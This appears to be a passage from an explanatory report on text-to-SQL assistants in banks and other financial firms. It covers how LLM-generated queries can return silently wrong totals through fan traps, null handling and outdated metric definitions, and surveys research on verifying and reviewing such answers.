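# Human review and verification of AI answers drawn from structured financial data

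## From a plain question to a figure from financial records

Text-to-SQL translates a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language most business databases use to select and compute data. Early systems relied on hand-written rules and templates. Large language models now do the translating, and banks, brokers, insurers and asset managers have begun to offer these systems to employees who cannot read or write SQL. For instance, a relationship manager at a bank wants to know the total balance of customers in the North region. She types the question into a chat window and, seconds later, reads that they hold 200,000 in total.

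A model reads descriptions of the bank's tables, picks the tables and columns that seem to fit the question, and writes a query. A database runs the query and returns a number, which the model puts into words. If the model picks the wrong columns or makes a mistake in the query, the database can still return a number without an error message.

### The ledger and the correct query

Banks keep accounts, customers and transactions as structured records, which means tables with fixed columns. In the everyday case that *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) describes, a bank saves each credit-card transaction as one row, with columns for the time, the payee, the spending category and the amount. The relationship manager's question needs two tables. The first, `accounts`, lists balances:

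| account_id | balance |
|---|---|
| A | 100,000 |
| B | 50,000 |
| C | 50,000 |

The second, `holders`, lists the people behind the accounts:

| account_id | customer_id | region |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | North |
| A | 2 | North |
| B | 3 | North |
| C | 4 | North |

Account A is a joint account, so it takes up two rows in `holders`. All four customers live in the North, and the correct total is 200,000. (A real bank would probably keep the region in a third table of customers. Leaving that table out keeps the example short.)

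The column `account_id` is a key. Each value appears once in `accounts`, where it identifies one account, but may repeat in `holders`, where it refers back to that account. The grain of a table is what one row represents, which is one account in `accounts` and one holder of one account in `holders`. A join matches rows in two tables through a shared key. Joining these tables on `account_id` produces four rows, two of which contain the balance of account A. An aggregate is a figure the database computes over many rows, such as a sum, count or average, and its value depends on the grain of those rows. Summing the balances over the four joined rows would count A's 100,000 twice.

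The following query avoids that:

```sql
SELECT SUM(balance)
FROM accounts
WHERE account_id IN (
    SELECT account_id
    FROM holders
    WHERE region = 'North'
);
```

The query is easiest to read from the inside. The inner `SELECT` goes through `holders`, keeps the rows where the region is North, and lists their account numbers: A, A, B, C. `FROM accounts` takes the balances from the table with one row per account. `WHERE account_id IN (...)` keeps each account whose number appears in the inner list, so A is counted only once even though it is listed twice. `SUM(balance)` then adds the three remaining balances. If one of A's holders lived in the South, the query would still count the full 100,000. Whether the bank wants that depends on how it defines a regional balance.

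Tripathi, Shetye and colleagues (2026), in *Tursio for Credit Unions*, describe the same mismatch of grain in a real system, Symitar, the most widely adopted core banking platform among credit unions. Symitar dates from the late 1970s and organises its data by account, but staff ask about members, for example which members have delinquent loans above $5,000. The paper comes from Tursio, which sells a search product for such data, and it mentions that the product has to prevent double counting.

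### How the model arrives at a query

Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field, define the task in one line:

Q̂ = arg max_Q Pr(Q | q, S)

Here q is the question, S is the schema (the tables and their columns), and Q is any query the model might write. The model returns Q̂, the query to which it assigns the highest probability given q and S. That query can still be wrong. To be correct in the survey's sense, a query must be valid SQL, and its result must match the answer the question implies.

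In the North question, roughly speaking, "total" becomes `SUM`, "balance" becomes the column of that name in `accounts`, and "customers in the North region" becomes the filter on `region`. The shared `account_id` column links customers to their balances. The matching is easy when only one column fits each word. Tripathi and colleagues point out that in a credit union's database, `close_date` may appear in the loan, account and card tables, so a request for accounts that closed last year has three candidate columns.

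Commercial databases make the matching harder still, because they often store codes where a person would expect words. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Sehanobish, Coelho and colleagues, 2026) describes FLINT, a system that Kensho Technologies runs as part of a financial data service. The request "Nvidia revenue from 2020 to 2025" requires six joins there, as well as the knowledge that Nvidia is company 32307, total revenue is item 28 and an annual period is type 1. The schema shows only that these columns hold whole numbers, so FLINT looks up the codes first. It searches the reference tables for the right item and period, and an outside service turns the company's name into its number. The model also receives a few similar questions with queries written by experts. It then selects tables and joins and writes the SQL. The median request takes 10 to 20 seconds.

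If the database returns an error, FLINT gives the model the error message and one chance to repair the query. If the query runs, FLINT sends the result straight to the user. The repair step can therefore catch a misspelt column but not a valid code for the wrong measure, because that query runs without an error.

COGNI, a system PayPal has deployed for its own analysts, adds a check before the query runs. Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* that fixed rules require the query to begin with one of two permitted words, contain no command that would destroy data, and refer only to columns that exist in the chosen tables. These rules protect the database, but they would let through a query that sums the wrong column, as long as that column exists.

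### What the employee sees

In a plain chat window, the relationship manager sees her question and the final answer. The interface hides the table descriptions, the choice of columns, the SQL, the raw result, and some other steps she might not guess were involved.

COGNI carries the measure, region and period of one question over to the next, so a user can follow up with "what about Germany?" It rewrites each question in standard terms before looking for an answer, and it may return a stored answer to an equivalent earlier question instead of running a new query. A request for average order value in EMEA (Europe, the Middle East and Africa) requires a formula, total payment volume divided by the number of transactions, and a region filter whose code is EU, EMEA, MEA or EUROPE, depending on the table.

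An employee's access rights can also affect a total without her knowing. In *Beyond Document Retrieval*, a design study of such systems, Ahmed (2026) considers a question about data that the employee is only partly allowed to see. The system can refuse, ask her to narrow the question, or answer from the permitted data and explain that it has done so. Without that explanation, she could mistake a partial total for a full one.

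Some products let users see how an answer is produced. FLINT lets analysts inspect the SQL, the codes and the intermediate steps, and Tursio shows users how it has interpreted a question before it runs the query. How much this helps depends on the reader. Flanagan, Das and colleagues (2025) at the bank BNY write in *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* that many of the employees who now receive generative AI tools may have limited technical knowledge. A relationship manager who doesn't know SQL would mostly have to pass a visible query to a colleague who can read it.

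### Running a query and reading the rows

A chat system can also use a quite different method without the user seeing it. It finds some rows and pastes them into the model's prompt as text. The model then reads the rows and writes an answer, doing any arithmetic itself rather than having a database do it. Ahmed distinguishes the two methods by the model's role, which is "translator and summarizer" in text-to-SQL and reader in the other method.

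Manulife and its US business John Hancock built a system of the reading kind for an insurance call centre, in production since May 2024. Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Technique on Unstructured and Structured Data Sources*, explain that the team merged its policy tables into three, totalling 4.5 million rows, and turned each row into a short piece of text. When a call-centre agent asks a question, a search finds the two to four pieces closest to it in meaning, depending on the data source, and the model answers from those. The team chose this design because text-to-SQL needs extra model calls, which add time and expense, and sometimes mistranslates the question.

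That is a reasonable choice for a call about one policy, since the answer sits in one or two rows. It cannot produce a regional total, because a handful of rows will not contain the balances of several thousand accounts, and a model that adds up the rows it receives will give a figure for the wrong set of accounts. Even where all the rows fit into the prompt, as the three accounts in the example would, Flanagan and colleagues caution that language models still struggle with tables, though they do not measure how badly.

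The two methods also leave different evidence for a checker. A database adds up balances exactly, and anyone with access can rerun the query on the same data. The checker then has to confirm only that the query selects the right rows and that the model copied the result correctly into its sentence. When the model does the sum itself, there is no query to inspect, so the checker has to redo the calculation from the records.

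### Uses in financial firms

FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists this kind of tool among the generative AI uses in its 2026 oversight report. The law firm Goodwin (2026) quotes the entry, which is called "Query" and covers retrieving "results from structured databases with natural language".

National Australia Bank announced one of the larger deployments in June 2026, using Genie, a product from the data company Databricks. *NAB breaks new ground with conversational AI data tool* (Martin, 2026) reports a saving of up to four days of development time per use case. Headlines about staff querying data in plain English slightly overstate the rollout. The tools were live among the bank's analysts, but broader use was still being explored, according to iTnews' *NAB taps Databricks' Genie AI tools to derive more value*. John Whiston, the bank's data executive, described how he wants bankers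 to use them. For example, a business banker about to visit a dentist in Queensland could ask how dentistry is doing in that area, and a retail banker could ask where local customers spend their money.

Corning Credit Union in the United States has gone further in giving ordinary staff access to data, connecting its core banking data to Tursio so that employees can search member records directly. Salivio (2026), in *Corning Credit Union adds plain-language search with Tursio*, reports that non-urgent data requests used to go through an intake committee and often took two to three weeks. By then, a vice president told her, "the requester had often lost focus on the problem". The old process was slow, but a person who understood the data handled the question before the requester got an answer.

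Employees ask such questions so they can act on the answers. The banker on her way to the dentist and a credit union employee who wants a list of members with overdue loans are both preparing to contact clients. AI Spectrum India reports that treasury staff at one lender use a similar system to pull liquidity positions and regional managers use it to ask about collections, with about 160 regular users and some 3,400 queries a month. The report doesn't name the lender, so it is hard to check. Such figures can inform decisions about limits, such as how much more a bank will lend in one region. They can also determine who receives a refund after a fee error (which firms call remediation), or go into a report to the board or a regulator. A banker who quotes a slightly wrong market figure to a dentist loses little, but a refund list that omits customers, or a wrong total in a regulatory return,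 does harm that the firm may not find for months.

### Verification, review, sign-off and audit

Firms use several words for checking, often loosely, but the differences between these words matter once someone acts on an answer. Suppose the relationship manager's figure of 200,000 is to go into a paper for the bank's board.

Verification means checking the answer against its question, query, data and definition. An analyst reads the SQL, confirms that it counts each account once, and compares the 200,000 with the region's balance in the finance department's ledger. Software can do part of this work.

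Review requires a person who checks the answer against that evidence and has the authority to reject the answer. The manager's team leader might see that the arithmetic is right but still send the figure back because the board asked about deposits and the total includes another kind of account.

Sign-off records that someone accepts responsibility for a figure. The head of regional banking enters her name and the date next to the figure and its intended use. If she has checked nothing herself, her signature is only as reliable as the verification and review that came before it.

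Six months later, the bank's internal auditors, who had no part in the work, audit a sample of the AI answers that reached the board. They rerun the queries on the data as it stood at the time and look for proof that the reviews took place.

The same words can also refer to checks on the system rather than on a single answer. Vanguard, the investment manager, has a text-to-SQL tool called Virtual Analyst, and HKU SPACE's *Building AI-ready data* reprints the company's own account of it. Vanguard recommends peer review before changes to data definitions go live, and it requires stakeholder sign-off for changes that affect key performance measures. It claims high accuracy for the generated queries but gives no figure. These controls make a good query more likely, but they don't include human review of an individual answer such as the relationship manager's 200,000. That figure would need a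 separate check or a query that the bank had approved in advance.

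## When a generated query counts as correct

The relationship manager's query returned 200,000, the right total for the North region. A colleague who calls that query correct could mean any of four things:

| Claim | What would disprove it |
|---|---|
| The query runs. | The database returns an error. |
| The figure is right today. | A separate calculation from the same data gives another figure. |
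| The query conforms to the approved definition. | The query and the definition give different figures on some set of data the firm could hold. |
| The query answers the question the employee meant. | She had something else in mind. |

An approved definition is the firm's official statement of what a measure includes, what it excludes and which date determines the period an item belongs to.

That a query runs is the weakest of these claims. A query that sums the balances over the joined rows also runs, but it returns 300,000. This is a silent error, a wrong result with no warning. If the bank had no joint accounts, the same query would correctly return 200,000, and nobody would notice the fault until a customer added a spouse to an account. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes tests in which faulty queries return the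 same result as the correct one until one more row is added to the data.

### A February refund against a January sale

Firms keep using queries written under definitions that have since changed. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. In its example, a firm reports its January sales using all the information it has by the end of February. A customer bought something for 100 in January and paid in full. The firm used to subtract each refund from sales in the month it paid the refund. Under its new definition, it subtracts the refund from the month of the original sale, even if that means restating an earlier month. A saved query still uses the old definition and subtracts only the refunds dated in January.

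| Data | January sales, old definition | January sales, new definition | Saved query |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sale alone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The sale and a February refund of 20 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

When the data contains only the sale, the saved query returns the correct figure under both definitions. Once the refund is added, its result is 20 too high under the new definition. The query was already out of date before the refund, but nothing in the data showed this.

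Zhu and colleagues write the claim that a figure is right today as follows, with Q for the query as before:

Exec(Q, D₀) ≃ Metric(C_v, a, D₀)

D₀ is the data the firm holds now, and Exec(Q, D₀) is the result of running the query Q on it. C_v is version v of the approved definition. The request, a, sets the measure, the period and a cut-off date, and events recorded after that date don't count. Metric(C_v, a, D₀) is the figure the definition gives for that request, and ≃ means that the two figures match under a fixed comparison rule.

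Conformance is a stronger claim:

∀D ∈ 𝒟(C_v, a): Exec(Q, D) ≃ Metric(C_v, a, D)

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and 𝒟(C_v, a) is the collection of all permissible sets of data. The query must return the figure the definition requires, whatever permissible data the firm might hold. With only the January sale recorded, the saved query meets the first condition under the new definition but fails this one.

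Data are permissible if they obey the rules of the database and of the business. For example, a refund must belong to a real sale and cannot exceed what the customer paid. If the query and the definition give different results on any permissible set of data, that set is a counterexample and shows that the query does not conform. Passing a hundred tests doesn't prove that it does, because the tests may have missed a counterexample.

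Whether a query is correct also depends on which version of the definition it uses. If an auditor wants January's figures as the firm originally reported them, the saved query is the right one to run.

### How often today's data hide the fault

To measure the problem, Zhu and colleagues wrote 32 pairs of old and new definitions. In 26 pairs the meaning changed, for instance in how refunds or tax were treated or which date set the exchange rate. The other six were controls, in which only the documentation or an unrelated measure changed. Two fairly small models run locally, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, each wrote one query for each definition, old and new. The prompt spelled out the definition each time.

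The researchers compared the old query with the old definition, the new query with the new definition, and the old query with the new definition. The last comparison represents a saved query that nobody has updated. The 32 pairs, two models and three comparisons gave 192 cases, or "query–definition cells". For each cell, the researchers ran the query on 381 small invented ledgers and compared the results with those of a separate program that applied the definition.

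The query agreed with the definition on every ledger in 36 of the 192 cells, did not conform in 144, and remained unresolved in 12. In 63 of the 144 nonconforming cells, the query still gave the right figure on the current data, so a firm that checked only that figure would have passed 44% of the nonconforming queries.

Out-of-date queries account for only part of this. Of the 64 old queries that the team checked against a new definition, 56 failed, but in an earlier pilot with 24 other pairs, 34 of 48 old queries also failed the definition the models had written them for. The most common fault in the pilot involved null, SQL's marker for a missing or unknown value. Many queries subtracted total refunds from total sales. When there are no refunds, SQL returns null for their total, and anything minus null is also null. An outer instruction then turned that null into zero, so the query reported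 zero sales in a month without refunds, though it could be correct in a month with even one.

Running a query on hundreds of ledgers is a lot of work for one question, so the researchers also tested queries on only eight. Eight ledgers taken in a generic order exposed 127 of the 144 nonconforming cells. Eight chosen to cover the definition's rules, such as a refund that crosses a month-end, exposed 137, a gain of 6.9 percentage points (95% interval 2.1 to 13.6). Giving priority to the rules that had just changed added nothing, so a firm could choose its test ledgers from the current definition alone. By design, none of these checks rejected any of the 36 agreeing queries, because a check rejects a query only when the figures differ on a ledger it has tested.

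A simpler check is to ask another language model whether the query fits the definition. In the pilot, gpt-oss-20b rejected 103 of 104 bad queries, but it also rejected 29 of the 33 queries that agreed with the definition on every ledger, so its verdict depended little on whether the query was correct. With a checklist and the current figures in its prompt, it wrongly rejected one of the 33 but caught only 68 of the 104. Comparing each query with the definition on eight well-chosen ledgers caught 101 of the 104, and each rejection came with a ledger on which a reviewer could rerun the comparison.

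Zhu and colleagues wrote the definitions, tables and ledgers themselves, and the two models are much weaker than the best ones available, so the failure rate of 144 in 192 does not predict the rate a bank would see. The test was lenient in one respect, because the prompt supplied the formula for currency conversion after nearly every query in development had rounded incorrectly. The finding about hidden faults is more likely to hold elsewhere, since it depends on what the data happen to contain.

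A firm also cannot assume that a model that gets a query right once will get it right again. When the team had the models write the pilot queries three more times, with some randomness in the output, some results conformed and others did not in 65 of the 144 cases.

### Accounts with no matching payment

Changing definitions are not the only way for today's data to hide a fault. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VeriPIE*, give the example of a search for accounts with no matching payment. Suppose the bank has the three accounts from before, A, B and C, and a `payments` table with one payment for A and one for B. One way to write the search uses `NOT IN`:

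```sql
SELECT account_id
FROM accounts
WHERE account_id NOT IN (
    SELECT account_id
    FROM payments
);
```

The inner `SELECT` lists the account numbers in `payments`, and the outer query keeps the accounts that are not on that list. Another version uses `NOT EXISTS`:

```sql
SELECT account_id
FROM accounts
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1
    FROM payments
    WHERE payments.account_id = accounts.account_id
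);
```

This query looks for a matching payment for each account and keeps the account if it finds none. Both return C.

Now a third payment arrives without an account number, so its `account_id` is null. The `NOT EXISTS` query still returns C, but the `NOT IN` query returns nothing. As the website boringSQL explains, SQL expands `NOT IN` into a chain of comparisons, so C stays in the result only if it differs from A, from B, and from null. The first two comparisons are true, but the third is "unknown" because null represents an unknown value. Together they make the whole condition unknown, and `WHERE` keeps a row only if its condition is true. The query drops every unpaid account for the same reason, however many accounts the bank has.

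The database gives no warning, because the behaviour is part of the SQL standard. A user of PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, reported a case like this, and Lane replied in *Sub-query having NULL row returning FALSE result* that the behaviour was expected.

If the bank defines an unpaid account as one whose number appears on no payment, the `NOT EXISTS` query conforms to that definition. The `NOT IN` query returns the right list today but will fail as soon as one payment lacks an account number. If the database rejected such payments, both queries would conform, because the database could not contain the data on which they differ.

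Even the `NOT EXISTS` query may not answer the employee's question. If she plans to send reminders to customers who haven't paid, listing C is risky because the unnumbered payment could be C's. Database researchers call an answer certain if it holds whatever the missing values are, and *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) recounts an earlier finding that SQL can return answers that are not certain and can also omit some that are. The empty list is defensible in this example because the data don't prove that any particular account is unpaid, but it is useless. If a thousand accounts had no matching payment and there were one unnumbered payment, the list would still be empty even though at least 999 customers owed money.

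### Searching for a database that separates two queries

VeriPIE is a text-to-SQL system from the company Knowidea and Georgia Tech that looks for such cases automatically. For each question, a model writes 16 candidate queries or query plans. The system runs them and groups those that return the same result. A simpler system would pick a query from the largest group. VeriPIE also searches for a small database, D′, on which two candidates disagree:

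Exec(Q₁, D′) ≠ Exec(Q₂, D′)

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method and illustrates it with a one-row table. One query keeps the row if its number is greater than 1, and the other if it is greater than 2. The software treats the number as an unknown, x, and writes logical conditions describing what each query would return for any value of x. It adds the condition that the two results differ, then passes all the conditions to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying them. The solver returns x = 2. The software builds that one-row table, runs both queries on it and confirms that the results differ. If no one-row table produces different results, the software tries two rows, and so on up to a limit.

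A tiny database is often enough to show that two queries differ. For the two payment queries, one account and one payment without a number are enough. SpotIt reports that allowing more than three rows per table exposed few further differences. It also tested the queries that one leading system had written for BIRD, a public set of test questions. In 207 cases, the query had passed on BIRD's own database, but the search found another database on which its result differed from that of the reference answer. Some of those reference answers were themselves wrong.

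Jha and colleagues tested VeriPIE on BIRD and on Spider, another public test set, which counts a query as correct only if it matches the reference on several databases. On Spider, VeriPIE's first choice was right for 72.05% of 1,034 questions. DeepEye, the system it builds on, reached 65.67% with the same underlying model. The older DIN-SQL reached 71.86%, two questions fewer than VeriPIE, but took about 12 seconds per question, compared with 40 for VeriPIE. On BIRD, VeriPIE scored 68.90% and DeepEye 68.45%.

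Less than half of the gain on Spider came from the search for counterexamples. When the team kept the candidates fixed and chose by shared results alone, the score was 71.28%, so the search and related checks added about eight correct answers. Each figure comes from a single run, and neither test set concentrates on finance. VeriPIE did better when it could offer two queries. One of them was right for 78.43% of the Spider questions, against 74.66% for DIN-SQL, but that helps only if someone can tell which of the two to use.

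Jha and colleagues argue that the main benefit is evidence a reviewer can examine. This seems fair, at least for a technical reviewer, because a two-row database on which the candidate queries return different results is far easier to discuss than two pages of SQL. But the examples should come from a solver and an actual run. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) tested a method in which a language model generates the counterexample instead, and the method rejected around 32% of correct queries.

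If the search finds no database on which the candidates return different results, they may still all be wrong, because they come from the same model and can share a misreading. If every candidate takes "balance" to mean the balance after pending payments, they will agree on any database, even if the employee wanted the balance before those payments. The search also has limits on size and time, so the queries might still return different results on a larger database.

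A reviewer cannot tell from a counterexample alone which query to keep. Klopfenstein and colleagues describe a question about how many male patients with a certain disease had tests in a given period and did not stay in hospital. Two queries both returned 2 on the original database but gave different results on another, because one counted patients and the other counted examinations. A hospital might want either figure, just as a bank might want the number of customers or the number of accounts.

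Human judgements confirm that an answer can match the reference on several databases and still be wrong. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, asked two SQL experts to judge answers from two models. Among the answers that matched the reference on every database in a test suite, the experts called 17.7% wrong for one model and 15.1% for the other. Failing the suite did not reliably show that an answer was wrong, either. An AI model audited the answers that had passed on the original database but failed on the wider suite, and attributed only 26.1% of these failures to a real error in meaning. Other causes included unclear questions, faulty references and test data that no real database would hold.

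### Questions with more than one right answer

Some questions have several correct answers until the person asking is more specific. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking for the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund. Indian investors can buy this fund through a Direct plan or a Regular plan, which costs more because its fees include a distributor's commission. Over the same three years, the Direct plan returned 14.72% a year and the Regular plan 13.97%. An assistant that gives one figure without naming the plan may be giving an accurate return for the wrong plan. They call this "frame collapse". They study it by giving language models fund records, not by having them generate SQL, but a text-to-SQL system faces the same choice whenever two columns or definitions fit the employee's question.

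In one of their three studies, the team tested badly labelled data by asking 22 questions in precise and vague wordings. The model received either a single record with an ambiguous field name or every candidate figure with a clear label. On the 14 questions where the ambiguous field did not hold the figure the user wanted, three models gave 96 wrong answers out of 126. With clear labels, they gave 7 wrong answers. When the user asked for the net inflow into equity funds, meaning new money minus withdrawals, GPT-4.1 instead reported the change in total assets, which was in a field called `growth`. That figure was 2.9 times too high. A model asked for clarification once in the 162 answers from ambiguous records.

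Not all newer models did better. On the same 14 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 38 of 126 answers and mostly pointed out the gap or asked about it, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrong in 99.

Another study gave eleven current models real records with both plans clearly labelled. Most models listed both, but column order largely determined which figure came first. In 130 of the 145 answers that showed both plans, the first figure came from the first column. The researchers did not test whether readers act on the first figure they see.

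In the remaining study, an investor asked how much he would receive if he sold his holding. In one case, the right answer depended on whether he lived in India, because the fund must withhold tax from non-residents. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the team chose because it had failed in earlier trials, looked up the investor's non-resident status in all 15 runs of one test, but in 14 of them it still repeated a calculator's figure for residents, which was 16,484 rupees too high. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered correctly in all 20 of their runs.

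Automatic checks struggle to catch faulty answers when the figures do appear in the data. As a judge, GPT-6.1 Sol recognised 40 of 44 mislabelled figures once it had the data and a dictionary explaining each field. But it passed 42 of 52 answers based on one unstated reading of a vague question, and rejected 17 of 61 acceptable answers.

Asking the user can reduce wrong answers, but a model may also ask when it doesn't need to. Yadav and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b, a small model, compare the question with the meaning of each field before it answered. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but plainly correct answers also fell, from 11 to zero, while questions back to the user rose from 1 to 33. The model asked in 21 of 53 cases even when clearly labelled data contained what it needed.

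Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad an unnecessary question is compared with a wrong answer. By the paper's calculation, the check is the best policy only if an unnecessary question is between half as bad and about as bad as a wrong answer. Below that range, the system should ask every time, and above it, the system should drop the check. For a figure in a board paper, an unnecessary question is surely much less than half as bad as a wrong answer, but the balance could be different for a banker who makes forty quick queries a day.

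All this evidence comes from one country and one type of product. AI models scored or read most of the answers, although a person with financial training checked a sample of 50 and largely agreed. The authors say their studies show how these errors arise, not how often they occur.

Asking also helps only if the model can use the reply. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 173 ambiguous questions about company filings. Meta's operating income for 2023, for example, is $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for the segment that contains its apps. Models given the intended reading answered over 90% of questions correctly, but the best model reached only 28.9% when it had to find out the reading by asking. GPT-5 scored 20.2% when it could choose whether to ask, and 1.5% when the researchers forced it through four rounds of questions. The test was harsh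 because the simulated user could reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know", whereas a real colleague would state the intended reading directly.

In text-to-SQL, *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that accuracy rose substantially when a model had to ask more questions before submitting its query. Each extra question helped less than the one before, and more of the questions were about points not critical to the answer. The two results may differ because the tasks and the permitted replies differ.

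A bank can settle some of these questions in advance. If its approved definition counts a joint account in full in each holder's region, the system doesn't need to ask the relationship manager about it. But it still has to ask her whether the board wants deposits or every kind of balance.

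## How totals built from account records go wrong

The relationship manager's total is right only if the query counts each account once. Perhaps the most natural query for her question fails to do so. It joins the two tables and adds up the balances:

```sql
SELECT SUM(balance)
FROM accounts
JOIN holders ON holders.account_id = accounts.account_id
WHERE region = 'North';
```

Before it adds anything, the database builds these rows:

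| account_id | balance | customer_id |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 1 |
| A | 100,000 | 2 |
| B | 50,000 | 3 |
| C | 50,000 | 4 |

The sum is 300,000. Database designers call this error a fan trap. A join repeats rows of one table, so a total computed afterwards counts the same money more than once. The bank cannot correct for it with a fixed percentage, because the excess depends on how many joint accounts there are and how much they hold.

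### Removing the duplicates

An analyst who spots the repeated 100,000 might change the first line to `SELECT SUM(DISTINCT balance)`, which adds each different value only once. That removes the second 100,000, but it also removes one of the two balances of 50,000, because the database compares amounts, not accounts. The new total is 150,000. If B had held 50,001, the total would have been correct, and the flaw in the query would have been hidden.

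A sound repair reduces `holders` to one row per account before the join:

```sql
SELECT SUM(accounts.balance)
FROM accounts
JOIN (
    SELECT account_id
    FROM holders
    WHERE region = 'North'
    GROUP BY account_id
) AS north
ON north.account_id = accounts.account_id;
```

The inner query returns A, B and C once each, so the join has three rows and the sum is 200,000, the same as for the `IN` query at the start.

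Even a correct regional total can mislead someone who adds it to others. Suppose customer 2 moves to the South and the bank counts a joint account in full in each holder's region. The North then has 200,000 and the South 100,000. Both figures follow the definition, but they add up to 300,000, while the bank holds only 200,000.

### A wrong total that matches the ledger

A control total is an independently produced figure, such as the region's balance in the finance department's ledger. Comparing an answer with it is a common step in review, and it would expose both the 300,000 and the 150,000. But two errors can cancel. Suppose `accounts` also has a status code:

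| account_id | balance | status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 1 |
| B | 50,000 | 2 |
| C | 50,000 | 2 |

At this bank, a `status` of 1 means an open current account and 2 means an open savings account. A model given only the column's whole numbers treats 1 as "open" and adds `status = 1` to the faulty join. The filter drops two of the three accounts, B and C, and the join counts A twice. The resulting total of 200,000 still matches the ledger exactly.

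With thousands of accounts, two errors will rarely cancel exactly, but they can partly offset each other. If double counting adds 4% and a wrong code removes 3%, the answer is about 1% too high, and a reviewer might attribute the difference to payments in transit. Counting the distinct accounts behind the figure would catch the problem in the example above, since the query used one account and the region has three.

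### Detecting a fan trap without the data

*Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) gives a rule for finding fan traps from the table definitions alone. It defines a table's grain as, in effect, a smallest set of columns that identifies each row. For `accounts`, that is `account_id`. For `holders`, it is `account_id` and `customer_id` together, since an account can have several holders and a customer can have several accounts.

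The grain of a join follows from the grains of the two tables:

G(result) = G(R₁) ∪ (G(R₂) − J)

R₁ and R₂ are the tables, G is the grain, and J is the set of columns that the join matches. The symbol ∪ combines two sets of columns, and the minus sign removes the columns in J. (The formula assumes that, outside J, neither table's grain fixes the other's. If one grain contains more of J than the other, that table has to be R₂. Here both contain `account_id`, so the order makes no difference.) For the ledger:

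G(result) = {account_id} ∪ ({account_id, customer_id} − {account_id}) = {account_id, customer_id}

A join has a fan trap if its grain is strictly finer than that of at least one of the joined tables. Here, each row of the result represents one holder of one account, which is finer than one row per account, so a sum of `balance` can count the same balance more than once. The result has the same grain as `holders`, so summing a column from that table would be safe. After the repair, the inner query has one row per account, the formula gives a grain of {account_id}, and there is no fan trap. The `IN` query also avoids the trap because it only filters `accounts` and never adds rows.

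This check would flag the faulty query even at a bank with no joint accounts yet, as long as the bank's rules allow them. A warning therefore means that the total could be wrong for some data the rules allow, so the check is closer to a conformance test than a test of today's figure.

A join can also inflate two totals at once. Suppose account A has two deposits, of 10 and 20, in one table and three fees of 1 each in another. Joining the tables on `account_id` pairs every deposit with every fee, producing six rows in which each deposit appears three times and each fee twice. Summing those rows gives 90 for deposits instead of 30, and 6 for fees instead of 3. Adding up deposits and fees separately for each account, then joining the totals, avoids the error.

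If A had one deposit and one fee, the join would produce a single row and both totals would be right. Small test samples often look like that. In a companion paper, *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026), Karayannidis therefore argues that firms should check the grain when they design a calculation instead of relying on tests with sample data. He proposes the same check for queries that AI systems generate. His evaluation on real systems is still in progress, so there is no figure yet for how many faulty queries the check would catch in practice. The theory has better support, because he has checked its proofs with the proof assistant Lean and tested the join rule on PostgreSQL.

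Even when it works as intended, the rule would not detect the wrong status code, because a filter leaves the grain unchanged. It also flags harmless joins. Repeating A, for example, does not change the largest balance in the four joined rows, which is still 100,000.

The check also relies on someone having declared the grain correctly. Karayannidis notes that data warehouses such as Snowflake and Databricks may record a key without enforcing it. If a faulty overnight load enters account B twice, `accounts` no longer has one row per account, and a query that passes the check will still count B twice.

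Current models can add conflicting records together even when their input contains both. *TrustDABench* (2026), a test of how reliably models analyse tables, includes a ledger of kitchen range hoods. The researchers added a second record for one model of hood, identical except that it listed 25 units instead of 43. The correct total was 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which record was valid. Claude Sonnet 5 added both records and reported 1,176 without qualification.

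### Old versions and wrong dates

Banks often keep earlier versions of a record so that they can reconstruct the past. A history table for account B might contain:

| account_id | valid_from | balance |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 January | 40,000 |
| B | 1 March | 50,000 |

Adding the column gives 90,000, an amount B never held. A correct query first picks the version in force on the chosen date, which gives 40,000 for the end of February and 50,000 for the end of March. Without that step, joining the history to a table with one row per account creates another fan trap.

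Picking the latest version can go wrong too. Suppose the bank saves a full list of each account's holders every day, and customer 2 leaves account A on Tuesday:

| saved_on | account_id | customer_id |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | 1 |
| Monday | A | 2 |
| Tuesday | A | 1 |

A query that takes the latest row for each account and customer returns both people, because Monday's row is the latest one for customer 2. The query should instead find the latest list for the account and return everyone on it. Karayannidis describes the same fault in a real customer order system, where deleted order lines reappeared.

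Month-end figures invite two further mistakes. Suppose B holds 50,000 on 31 March and 20,000 on 3 April. If `accounts` stores only current balances, a query run on 3 April for the March board paper returns 20,000 without any warning. A separate table of month-end balances avoids that, but it needs care of its own:

| account_id | month_end | balance |
|---|---|---|
| B | 28 February | 50,000 |
| B | 31 March | 50,000 |

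Summing this column for the first quarter gives 100,000. Adding payments made in February and March gives a meaningful total, but adding balances from two dates mostly counts the same money twice.

Closed accounts can push a total in either direction. Take two accounts in a table that keeps the last balance before closure:

| account_id | balance | closed_on |
|---|---|---|
| B | 50,000 | |
| D | 30,000 | 10 March |

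The query must leave D out of today's total, or it returns 80,000 instead of 50,000. It must include D in the total for the end of February, when the account was still open. A filter that keeps only accounts open today gets today's total right but understates the February total by 30,000.

### Currencies, averages and counts

If one account holds 100,000 US dollars and another 100,000 Japanese yen, the sum of the `balance` column is 200,000 of no currency at all:

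| account_id | balance | currency |
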